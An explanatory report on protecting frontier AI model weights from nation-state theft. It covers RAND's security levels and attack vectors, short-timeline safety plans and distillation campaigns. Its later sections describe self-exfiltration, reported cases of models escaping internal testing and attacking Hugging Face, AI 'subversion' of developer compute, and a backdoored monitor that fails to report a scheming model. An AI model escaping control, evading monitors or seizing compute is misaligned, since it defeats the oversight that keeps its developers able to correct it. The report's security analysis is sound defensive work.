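# Can AI Developers Protect Model Weights from Nation-States by the Late 2020s?

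## What does it mean to protect model weights from a state?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns during training, which together determine how it turns an input into an answer. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, contains an enormous number of them. Developers store the weights in a file, which runs to terabytes for the most capable models, usually called frontier models. A copy of the file works exactly as well as the original. Copying protected data out of its owner's systems without permission is called exfiltration. Whether leading developers can prevent exfiltration by the intelligence service of a major state before the end of the decade depends partly on what "prevent" means.

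Someone who steals a frontier model's weights avoids the cost of training it, along with the work of collecting data and improving the algorithms. RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organization whose five-level security scale is widely used in this field, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are fragments of words. The thief still needs computers to run the model and must know its architecture, the layout of the network that the weights fit into, though the structure of the weights may reveal it.

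A stolen copy also escapes the developer's control. When someone uses a model through a website or a programming interface (an API), each request goes to the developer's servers, where separate software can screen it, log it, withhold the answer or suspend the account. That software isn't part of the weights, so a thief who runs the model on other machines avoids these controls, and the developer can't see how it is used. Training does put some restraint into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests, but whoever holds the weights can alter them. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that end users can inspect, modify and operate a model whose developer has published the weights; a thief can do the same with stolen weights.

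A developer also cannot take back a leaked file. RAND counted one leak, and arguably a second, of a model that ranked among the most capable of its time. It cites a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

### Why guard the weights and not something else

A developer has other secrets, including its training data, source code and methods. RAND concentrated on the weights partly because they are the product of all the spending on the other secrets, and partly because they are easier to guard. An engineer can memorize an architecture, many people need to know it to do their jobs, and much of the training data came from public sources. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that weights can sit on a small number of secured servers, while know-how spreads through code, documents and conversations.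 Very few tasks require anyone to read the weights in full. For example, a system that serves customers only has to let text in and out.

The large size of model weights also helps the defender, who can cap the rate at which data leaves. One of RAND's examples is a server that returns no more than 400 kilobytes an hour to the researchers who use it. That limits the total to about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or a third of one percent of a one-terabyte model. A thief might need to copy less data by storing each weight at lower precision or taking only part of the model, so RAND advises developers to assume the effective size is at least ten times smaller. At one-tenth the size, copying the model would still take more than 28 years.

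However, the margin depends on the total across all channels. RAND also suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could move 600 gigabytes a year, more than half of that model. RAND acknowledges that the approach may stop working if much smaller models acquire dangerous abilities.

### Five classes of attacker

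RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in May 2024 by Sella Nevo and five coauthors, draws on public records of real attacks and interviews with 32 people: eight senior security staff and six other senior staff from frontier AI companies, six information security specialists from national security agencies, six prominent figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organizations, and two specialists in insider threats (theft, leaks or sabotage by people with legitimate access). It lists a method of attack if there was evidence of its use in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

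The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. They saw the draft estimates, objected to some, and debated them at in-person workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the methods, and the authors set the published scores by judging where opinion centered rather than by calculating an average.

RAND's word for an attacker's strength is operational capacity, or OC. Each of the five classes has a matching security level, or SL.

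| Class | People | Time | Budget | What the attacker starts with | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Nothing | SL1 |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or legitimate access | SL3 |
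| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100, including spies and physical operatives | A year | $10 million | State resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

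The classes describe operations rather than organizations, so the same intelligence service can mount an OC4 operation in an ordinary week and an OC5 operation when its government badly wants something. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. An OC5 operation has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. A developer that reliably stops a state's routine attempts has reached SL4, but it has not shown that it could stop that state's highest-priority operations.

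OC3 groups insiders with criminal gangs. The pairing is odd, but the stated reason is that stopping either takes a similar investment. The class covers a disgruntled employee who acts alone, whereas an employee recruited by a foreign service is part of a much larger operation.

The definition of SL5 is also worded more weakly than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the matching attackers, while SL5 requires only that someone "could plausibly" claim that the system thwarts most of the attackers at that level.

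### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or routes by which an attacker gets closer to the weights, in nine categories. Fifteen are conventional hacking: four involve running unauthorized code, four use stolen or guessed credentials, four undermine the access control system itself, and three go around it, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure server. Five are specific to AI, such as exploiting flaws in machine-learning software, or distillation, which means training a new model on the target's outputs. Three give access to data or networks by unusual means like eavesdropping. Seven are physical, from leaving a malicious USB stick in the parking lot to a military takeover. The other eight go through suppliers (three) or people (five).

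Almost all of these have been used before. Lapsus$, a loosely organized group that included teenagers, used social engineering to compromise credentials and break into Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta and Samsung. In the SolarWinds attack, hackers tampered with a supplier's software and used it to reach Microsoft, Intel, Cisco, the Pentagon and the US government's own cybersecurity agency. Cuba recruited Ana Montes because she opposed US policy in Central America, and she spied for it from inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade.

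Stuxnet, the operation against Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz, combined several categories of attack. It used at least four zero-days, software flaws that the defender does not know about and so has not patched. Yahoo News reported that the attackers also set up multiple front companies to get a single mechanic into the plant with a USB device. Natanz shows the limits of an air gap, the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside world. People can still carry devices across the gap, and the system can also be connected by accident. One of RAND's experts estimated that classified networks, which are supposed to have no link to the internet, have about 300 unintended communication events a year.

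Each feasibility score, from 1 to 5, represents a range of probabilities that a single operation succeeds. A selection of scores shows where a state attacker is more likely to succeed than a criminal one.

| Attack vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Bribes and cooperation | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Less secure copies of sensitive data | 40–60% | over 80% | over 80% |
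| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Placing a trained candidate in a job | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Armed break-in | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Side-channel attacks (reading leaked signals) | up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Military takeover | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% |

In the full table, 13 vectors have better than a 60 percent chance of success at OC3, 18 at OC4 and 29 at OC5. The number above 80 percent rises from two to nine to 20. Nine vectors, including placing a job candidate at the company and breaking in with guns, get the lowest score for every attacker below OC4 (the text of the report counts eight). A company that plans only for criminals could reasonably ignore them.

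States differ from criminal groups in more than budget, as their access to zero-days shows. A criminal group may buy or find one or two of these unknown software flaws, but a state can arrange a steady supply. Chinese law, for instance, requires researchers to disclose them to the government before telling the product's maker. An attacker with 50 zero-days can get through monitoring software and a second line of defense that may stop an attacker with two.

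These percentages estimate the chance that the most capable actor in each class succeeds at a step that brings it closer to stealing the weights, not the chance that a state steals a particular model's weights. A real theft needs a chain of such steps. The estimates also assume that the target is an average technology company with SL1 defenses, except where the vector is itself an attack on a stronger defense. They therefore overstate the risk to a well-defended laboratory.

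But the scores may also understate what a state can do, because they concern one operation and a state can try again. A method with a 30 percent chance of success has about an 83 percent chance of working at least once in five independent attempts. Many of the national security experts also said that the vast majority of top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public, so a list based on known cases tends to understate states' abilities. The framework is least certain about OC4 and OC5, the classes that matter most for protection against states. The experts agreed much less about these than about the weaker classes, and side channels and zero-days at scale were among the most disputed items.

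### What separates SL3, SL4 and SL5

RAND drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the measures it considers roughly the minimum. The scores helped RAND assign measures to levels. A measure against a given vector belongs in the lowest level whose attackers have more than a negligible chance of using that vector. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
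|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights sit | A few centrally managed locations, on dedicated machines | A physically separate setup with a small number of defined connections | A completely isolated network, or tamperproof devices that cannot output the weights |
| Limits on outflow | Copy-resistant software, a capped output rate (for example 1% of the weights' size a year) or an isolated network | Hardware caps on all connections together (for example 5% a year) | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, with several people approving each transfer |
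| Hardware | Reputable suppliers | Code audits for all devices; confidential computing where available | Formal proofs of correctness for key components; only in-house or exceptionally trusted suppliers |
| Staff | Background checks for all; screening every six months for those with access | A reliability program like the one for US nuclear weapons personnel | Nobody works on the system alone; physical protection for key people |
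| Security team | At least two dozen people or 5% of headcount, one with experience of state-level hackers | About 100 people, at least ten with that experience | An additional team that hunts for unknown flaws |
| Government yardstick | NIST SP 800-171, for sensitive unclassified data | FedRAMP High, for federal cloud services | Protection equivalent to Top Secret/SCI |
| Independent security layers | 2 | 4 | 8 |

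SL3 mainly reduces the number of places where something can go wrong. Its designers assume that the attacker already has some access the defender does not expect, perhaps as an employee. So even authorized staff cannot read the weights directly, except on an isolated network. RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to have rate-capped access, 50 to have direct access on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies.

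At SL4 the defender stops trusting software at the critical points. A limit on outflow set only in code offers little protection against an attacker with a stock of zero-days, so SL4 enforces the limit in hardware, for example with low-bandwidth cables. SL4's 5 percent cap covers every connection to the protected setup, while SL3's 1 percent cap covers only one type of access, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean a looser limit. SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted in memory and hidden even from the machine's operator while processing it.

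SL5 adds isolation like that used by intelligence agencies. Its reference to Top Secret/SCI includes the rules for SCIFs, which are rooms or buildings constructed to US government specifications for handling the most sensitive intelligence. It also includes TEMPEST, the US standards against eavesdropping on signals that equipment leaks through the air or along power lines. Side-channel attacks exploit these leaks. Many experts think these attacks are too slow to steal terabytes of weights, but they can steal the key that decrypts them.

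A fully isolated network suits training and some research, but not a product with customers. For products, RAND proposes a larger version of the hardware security module, a hardened device that already protects the master keys of internet encryption. The device would hold the weights and answer queries, but have no function for releasing the weights. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device for AI models and judged SL5 unattainable for the time being.

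The last row of the table, which requires eight independent security layers at SL5, may be the most demanding. RAND counts a layer as independent only if the experts believe it would stay secure after every other layer had failed completely, and testers must attack each one separately. The number eight is a judgment about how quickly a top state can surprise defenders, not a calculation.

### A benchmark and its limits

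Each security level has a definition and a benchmark. The definition states a result, such as stopping most OC5 operations, and the benchmark lists measures that experts think might produce it. A developer can put every measure in place and still miss the result if one server is misconfigured or one vendor's product has a back door. Strong defenses against hacking won't protect a company if its technicians can be bribed. *Securing AI Model Weights* describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and it leaves open which level any given model needs.

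Their experts disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, including states, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Several insisted that the number of people with access to the weights must fall to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. They also debated heatedly the value of capping outflow. They overwhelmingly agreed on the need for sound basic infrastructure and on confidential computing as the next step. "SL5" is therefore best read as an informed group's rough description of what might work against an attacker few of them had seen in action. A developer claiming to have reached it would need evidence beyond a completed checklist.

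Most of the analysis also assumes a foreign state working in secret. Protecting weights is much harder for a company whose own government is willing to use its powers against companies in its territory, and RAND did not try to design for that case.

The framework covers theft of the weights but not other things a hostile state might do, such as sabotage or secretly alter a model, steal the ideas behind it, or misuse it through an ordinary user account. In later work for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the same five classes of attacker but define separate protection levels for know-how, so a company could be at level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, also widened the aim to include preventing sabotage and malicious modification, and proposed that the US government build and own the data centers that would meet this broader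 aim.

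## Why do plans for short timelines put security first?

RAND left open which security level a given model needs. Many people who work on AI risk want SL5, or at least SL4, for an AI system that can do the job of a leading AI researcher. A developer with such a system could run thousands of copies, have them build a better successor, and repeat the process with the successor. If this automated AI research sped up progress sharply, it would cause what is called an intelligence explosion. That could end in superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every kind of thinking. People who expect this within a few years have "short timelines."

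Plans for short timelines put security first because making advanced AI systems safe takes slow, careful work, and a developer has time for it only if less careful rivals are well behind. A rival that stole the weights would catch up, and its copy would run without the developer's safeguards. Defenses against a state also take years to build, so developers must start long before the dangerous model exists. If all of this is right, much of the value of other safety work depends on security.

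### What the plans ask for

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument widely known in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In its security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, he treated artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) as a real possibility within three to four years, and called for an immediate crash effort on security. He wanted all data centers, including those that serve customers, to be air-gapped and as physically secure as the most secure military bases. All research staff would work in SCIFs, hold security clearances, take regular integrity tests and have less freedom to leave. Running any code would require sign-off from several people, and the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, or a similar body would continually test the system by attacking it.

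*What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) assumed a less cooperative developer, one that expected to build AGI by 2027 and would not accept a delay of more than three months. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, set two minimum goals. The first AI that greatly speeds up research must not be successfully scheming, that is, secretly working against its developers. And the weights must have SL4 protection or higher by the time an AI can replace a top researcher. He also wanted security to protect algorithmic insights and prevent large unauthorized training runs inside the company, which someone could use to alter a model without stealing it. He thought developers probably couldn't implement every SL5 measure within two or three years, so they would have to pick the most important ones. He also wanted each company's security team to get new models about three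 months before customers do, so that it could use them to attack and repair the company's own systems.

Asher Brass replied that a company at SL4 should expect an OC5 attacker to steal its weights if the attacker makes the theft a top priority. This follows from RAND's definitions, and it is a problem for any plan that relies on only a few organizations having the most advanced models.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project released in April 2025, is a forecast rather than a plan, but the theft of model weights is one of its turning points. Dean (2025) worked out the scenario's security details in *Security Forecast*. He counted a developer as reaching a security level only if it had a 95 percent chance of stopping the type of attacker that level is meant to stop from stealing its weights within two months. This is a far stricter test than RAND's "could plausibly"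 claim for SL5. In the scenario, the leading US company has reached only level 3 when China steals its best model in early 2027. After the theft, a top-priority government effort takes about 12 months to raise security from level 3 to level 5.

The SL5 Task Force is working on the engineering this argument calls for. It belongs to the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, and brings together about 50 people from AI companies, chip suppliers, data center operators and national security. The institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the aim as making SL5 available to US developers in the coming years, so that they could activate it within three to six months of choosing to. The group thinks that, by default, SL5 will probably arrive after automated AI research. Its senior director, Lisa Thiergart, gives a target of 2028 in her Foresight Institute speaker profile,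 *Lisa Thiergart* (2026). She wants to keep unsafe models away from malicious states and groups, and to contain models that might escape human control. Containment would give researchers more time to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend.

A 2026 plan from the AI Futures Project gives security a smaller role. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on July 9 that the group wanted to delay superintelligence to 2040. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China do this through a joint agreement called Plan A. A supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, calls for weight security that holds up against states. It says a leak would speed up covert projects and increase misuse, but that neither result would be "necessarily fatal." It expects that weight security will probably become necessary once AI systems match top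 human experts. Meanwhile, it calls for publishing nearly all AI research, which is close to the opposite of what Aschenbrenner wanted.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to get safety right. With a lead of only one or two months, he expected no margin, because both sides would race through the intelligence explosion. Hobbhahn's imagined company would accept a three-month delay. Dean assumed an American lead of about six months before the theft. A developer with a six-month lead could pause for three months and still be ahead, but if a theft cut the lead to one month, the same pause would put the developer two months behind.

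But a lead only lets a developer pause without being overtaken. Someone still has to choose to pause, and the argument is weaker on that point. Hobbhahn assumed, to be conservative, that nobody would be willing to stop racing, and hoped that the winner would use its first human-level AI systems for safety and security work. A lead over China also does little for a company whose closest competitor is American. In *Implications of the AI security gap* (2025), Dan Braun, then Hobbhahn's colleague at Apollo Research, thought it very likely under short timelines that other Western groups, and perhaps Chinese ones, would build AGI within a year of the first. If he is right, even a company whose weights could not be stolen would have a lead of less than a year, and it would have commercial reasons not to spend that time on a pause.

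In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the extra time comes from an agreement that each government can verify, rather than from a national lead. The group expects open research to weaken the motive for racing. One of its examples is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which lets people monitor them. Many researchers want to keep that reasoning readable, yet each company has a reason to explore designs that think in a form people can't read, in case a competitor develops one first. If companies could see and copy each other's methods, such a design would make monitoring harder without giving any of them a lasting advantage. Weight security would still matter under the agreement, since leaked weights would help anyone who was secretly breaking it. So there is a case for protecting the weights even if a national lead turns out to be a poor way to gain time.

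The argument also assumes that the rival would be less careful. Aschenbrenner thought China might skip precautions because even a few months' lead in superintelligence could be militarily decisive. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. In September, the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic researchers warn about. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Days later, President Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. But *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) adds that the *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down, and that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next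 model to be "fully self-training."

There is reason to expect any thief to be careless, whatever its country. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research and once worked on security at Anthropic, argued that a group that feels enough pressure to steal a model is not a typical AI developer and is unlikely to follow the slow procedures the model's maker had planned. This seems right for a thief under pressure, but a state may steal a model simply because stealing is cheap.

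### What would a thief gain?

The lead lost to a theft depends on which model is stolen. Aschenbrenner conceded that stealing GPT-4 would have helped China little without the methods behind it. But an automated researcher can help whoever steals it develop the missing methods, and then successor models. He most feared the theft of such a model just before an intelligence explosion.

The thief would still need enough computers to run many copies of the model. AI 2027 gives China a site with 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, about as much as one leading American company has. Even so, Dean describes the theft only as narrowing the American lead significantly. The developer keeps its own copy and continues its work. A thief with few chips would speed up its AI work less, though it could still misuse the model. If rivals can catch up in other ways, protecting the weights preserves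 less of the lead.

The claim about safeguards has better evidence. Ladish's group removed the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had released, for a few hundred dollars. Other safeguards run on the developer's servers, so they aren't stolen with the weights, and a thief has no obligation to rebuild them. These include safeguards from AI control, a field that tries to get useful work out of a model that may be scheming, often by having a weaker but trusted model check what it does. Hobbhahn concluded that most alignment work would have far less effect after a theft, because nobody could guarantee that the people running the model were using that work.

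Alignment work would still have some effect if a model were stolen. The developer's own copy would remain under its safeguards, and the thief would have selfish reasons to want a model that doesn't scheme against its new owner. If researchers had published a cheap method for preventing scheming, a foreign government would probably adopt it. But it would have no such reason to keep restrictions on weapons research. Theft therefore undermines protection against misuse more than it undermines alignment.

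### Starting before the need

Hobbhahn argued that some of the measures that will matter most when AI research becomes automated may take a few years to develop but don't feel urgent now, so they will exist only if a developer acts with a lot of foresight. The consultancy Gladstone AI described the same problem with hardware in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). It warned that moving supply chains to the United States would take years, "time we may not have," while building with existing components could put Chinese back doors inside the most sensitive data centers.

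The SL5 Task Force proposes separating preparation from use. Engineers write the standard and build the prototypes first, and a developer activates the full regime only when it decides that it must. This spares staff years of restrictions that may be premature, and it makes the case for starting now less dependent on an exact forecast of AI progress. Protection would still begin three to six months after the decision, so a company that accepts at most three months' delay could not wait to decide until its automated researcher was finished. Someone would have to foresee that moment and persuade the company to act in time.

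Braun doubted that organizations can change so fast. He predicted that if a security team finished an SL5 system and told everybody to use it, staff would complain that they could no longer do anything useful, and the system would collapse. SL5 also limits outside software, so a company would have to write many of its own tools. These would have more undiscovered flaws than popular public tools, which many more people have used and debugged. Aschenbrenner favored tightening security in steps for a different reason. He expected the US government to demand a crackdown eventually, and thought that starting from scratch at that point would slow research far more than gradual change. Both arguments suggest that developers should adopt parts of the regime early, even if they leave the most disruptive parts until later.

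### Precondition or one task among several?

"Security first" could mean that other safety work loses much of its value without security. Hobbhahn's plan doesn't support the stronger reading that developers should finish security before they turn to anything else, since it lists security as one of several indispensable measures, along with monitoring models, controlling those that may be scheming, and learning why they scheme. Security also depends on alignment work for much of its value, because a well-guarded model that deceives its developer is still dangerous.

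Ladish had a practical reason to give security priority anyway. Alignment may require discoveries that nobody yet knows how to make, but he thought securing weights needed no new fundamental science and called it one of the most tractable problems in AI safety. If he was right, money and engineers would bring more predictable progress in security than in alignment, even if alignment is the larger problem.

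Security can also hinder the research it protects. Braun suspected that strict measures would slow safety research even more than other research, because most safety research consists of probing the most capable model available. Under SL5, fewer people could do that, and researchers would have to wait for approval before running experiments, discuss ideas with fewer colleagues and see fewer of other teams' results. Limits on exporting data would especially hurt interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. Researchers also couldn't freely use the newest models as assistants, which would be a greater loss as the models improve. Slower research would therefore use up some of the time that security saves. Braun considered this a minimal sacrifice for anyone building a technology that might cause extreme harm.

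Braun worried more about sabotage, which could lead to catastrophe even if a developer protected its weights completely. SL5 tightly limits what leaves the isolated network, but training a model requires bringing in large amounts of data. An attacker could plant a hidden trigger in the training data of a trusted model that monitors a more powerful one, so that it fails to report what the powerful model is doing. If the powerful model was scheming, it could then act freely. If it was well aligned, it might have fewer controls around it, and the attacker would only need to undo its alignment. Braun expected adversaries to care less about sabotage than theft, but he thought sabotage would be so much easier against a reasonably secure developer that people concerned about AI going rogue should worry about it more.

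Treating security as a strict precondition also undervalues partial protection. Braun pointed out that the states with the best intelligence services don't want terrorists to have a dangerous model either, so a state that stole one would have reason to guard it. A developer that stopped every attacker except those few states would still limit how many groups had the model. This weakens Brass's objection to SL4. Such a company probably couldn't preserve its lead over a state determined to steal its model, but it could keep the model from criminal gangs and from states that attack with less effort or skill. How useful that is depends on whether the main danger is a race between great powers or misuse by many smaller groups.

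### Would the same defenses hold a model in?

Hobbhahn and Aschenbrenner both wanted security against a model's own escape as well as against spies. Such an escape is usually called self-exfiltration, which Dean defines as an AI copying itself to storage outside the buildings where its overseers intended it to stay. Some defenses work against both threats, such as a hardware cap on outgoing data, which slows a model sending out its own weights as much as it slows a spy. This is why Aschenbrenner wanted developers to build and test such models in air-gapped data centers.

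Some evidence supports this worry. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out an autonomous attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes this as one of several cases in which models escaped internal testing and hacked companies. Escaping a test is easier than moving terabytes of weights past a cap, but it shows that models can cross boundaries their developers set.

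A model is also an unusual insider because it works inside the perimeter all day, may write the code that runs there, and can do damage without leaving. Dean separately forecasts "subversion", in which an AI gains control of enough of the developer's computers to run unmonitored work. Limits on outflow would not prevent this. His route to top-level protection for algorithmic insights in 2028 relies mostly on superhuman AI systems to watch people and make security decisions. If those systems might be untrustworthy, this route gives a possible attacker control over the defenses. Thiergart's containment could give alignment researchers more time, but only in combination with the control and monitoring work that Hobbhahn ranks alongside security.

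### What does secrecy cost?

Strong security restricts inspectors as well as spies. *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), by a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes this problem after the group prepared a report on loss-of-control risk at AI companies. METR had to justify in advance how each piece of information it hoped to publish related to that risk. It could ask whether a model reasons in a form people can't read, but could not make an open request such as "describe your training process in detail." Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact anything they chose. For months only a tiny group within METR could discuss the material, and when more people saw it, they raised many new considerations. In a related exercise, the only METR employee who knew how it was going had to hide what he knew in meetings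 with his manager for three weeks.

Protecting the weights conflicts little with outside scrutiny, because outsiders can study a model without taking a copy. In the AI Futures Project's preferred design, anyone could buy computing time inside the research data centers and run experiments on unfinished models, while the weights stayed in a database that no human could view. The main conflict is over algorithmic insights. Aschenbrenner considered these more urgent to protect than the weights, and the clearances, SCIFs and information silos he proposed would hide much of what METR wants to examine. Hobbhahn wanted developers to secure their insights and publish detailed safety plans "minus secret information," which leaves open the hard question of what counts as secret.

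The AI Futures Project roughly estimated that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak if companies published nearly all their research, about 47 percent if researchers worked inside a security boundary but could go home, and 14 percent if they could neither leave nor send anything out. The group says it has no security expertise and would welcome better forecasts. It accepts the 67 percent leakage because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects, and thinks governments will regulate badly if their only well-informed advisers work for the companies. It concedes that full openness might discourage a company from doing safety research that could embarrass it, and that leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably object. A critic of the plan, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), also favored broad public knowledge of how companies train their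 models but doubted this way of achieving it.

This much openness also makes the weights somewhat harder to secure. The design caps outgoing data at about one megabyte per second, or about 2.6 terabytes a month, which is roughly fifty times the 50 gigabytes that RAND's SL5 benchmark allows. But everything that leaves would go into a public record, so a thief would have to disguise the weights as research results. The group warns, when discussing a more closed design, that someone could hide encoded weights in written reports.

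Others defend secrecy as a way to slow research everywhere. In the discussion under AI 2040, one commenter argued that open research might spread a learning method so efficient that people could build superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted security clearances and criminal penalties for sharing advanced methods, as with nuclear weapons. Another participant answered that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and developers' safety claims. Both may be right, in which case the choice depends on whether dangerous discoveries or poor oversight is the more pressing threat.

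### Should developers stop until they are secure?

In December 2026 Harjas, in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, used the precondition to argue for halting. American developers often justify their pace by the need to stay ahead of China. Harjas replies that a state could easily steal from them, so building an automated researcher would erase the American lead at the worst possible moment and leave none of it to use for safety. Harjas concludes that it makes no sense for America to let the companies push the frontier until they can withstand attacks by states. Zvi Mowshowitz had argued similarly in *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions*, a response to Aschenbrenner. He thought it a mistake for major developers to advance their models faster, and listed security among the problems that would have to be fixed before he changed his mind.

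Aschenbrenner had seen the same difficulty but wanted security so that America could keep going. He wrote that a developer close to superintelligence but years from adequate defenses could either press ahead and deliver it to China, or wait and risk losing its lead. If the lead is six months and getting from level 3 to level 5 takes 12 months, as in Dean's figures, a complete halt would last twice as long as the lead. That would erase it unless China also slowed down or depended on copying American work. A developer that kept going would lose its lead only if a theft succeeded. Halting therefore protects a lead better than racing does only if theft is close to certain or the rival stops too.

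Harjas has a better case if the goal is to delay dangerous systems. A rival can't steal a model that nobody has built, and building its own would take longer than copying one. Someone who fears the arrival of automated researchers more than a Chinese lead could reasonably prefer a slower race with no clear leader. But a company that stopped alone would mostly lose its position to an American competitor with similar security weaknesses, so the rule would have to bind the whole industry, and a government would have to be willing to impose it. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue at least that Washington should treat these companies' security as a national responsibility, not a private business decision.

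A narrower rule would slow developers less. They could keep improving other models but would not complete an automated researcher until their defenses were ready for it. This is close to Hobbhahn's condition that SL4 or better be in place when an AI can replace a top researcher. The company he imagines would accept at most three months' delay, so it would break the rule if its defenses were even six months late.

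## Would rivals get the capability without the weights?

Holding back an automated researcher until its weights are secure makes sense only if rivals need those weights to match its capability, and they may not. A rival can train its own model on a better model's answers, hire someone who knows how the better model works, or download a free model that is nearly as good. If these routes close most of the gap within months, a developer that spends years reaching SL5 will be protecting a model that rivals have already roughly matched. This is probably the best argument against prioritizing weight security. It works well for models that are on sale, but much less well for a model that the developer keeps to itself.

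### Learning from the answers

A company can distill a rival's model without breaking in to steal the weights. It sends the stronger model many thousands of prompts about the skills it wants, keeps the good answers and trains its own model, the student, to give similar ones. It can also ask the stronger model to write out its reasoning, so that the student learns the method as well as the answer, or to grade the student's attempts. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use.

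The most detailed official account of distillation by Chinese companies is a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens through millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They also said that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy.

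The requests reached the models through cloud providers, the developers' own APIs, and resellers that remove information about the user. A gray market of "transfer stations" got around the developers' regional restrictions. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams, and their software switched routes automatically when a developer blocked one. The agencies concluded that all this significantly shortened the companies' development time and cut the cost of training a frontier model. They called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

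SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that, in the advisory, the agencies inferred that the Chinese government knew about the distillation but gave no direct evidence of this. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, but V3 and R1 came out before either of those models. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1.

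Anthropic had described the same practice seven months earlier in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The agencies' account and Anthropic's agree on how the campaigns work, but they are not fully independent, because the agencies repeat some of Anthropic's findings. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter.

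Developers can make distillation slower and more expensive. The agencies advised them to look for accounts that hit their maximum usage at once, to share information with each other, and to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. But one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed its traffic with ordinary customers' requests. Even with perfectly secured weights, a developer that sells answers to the public cannot keep all of them from a determined buyer.

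### What the copy lacks

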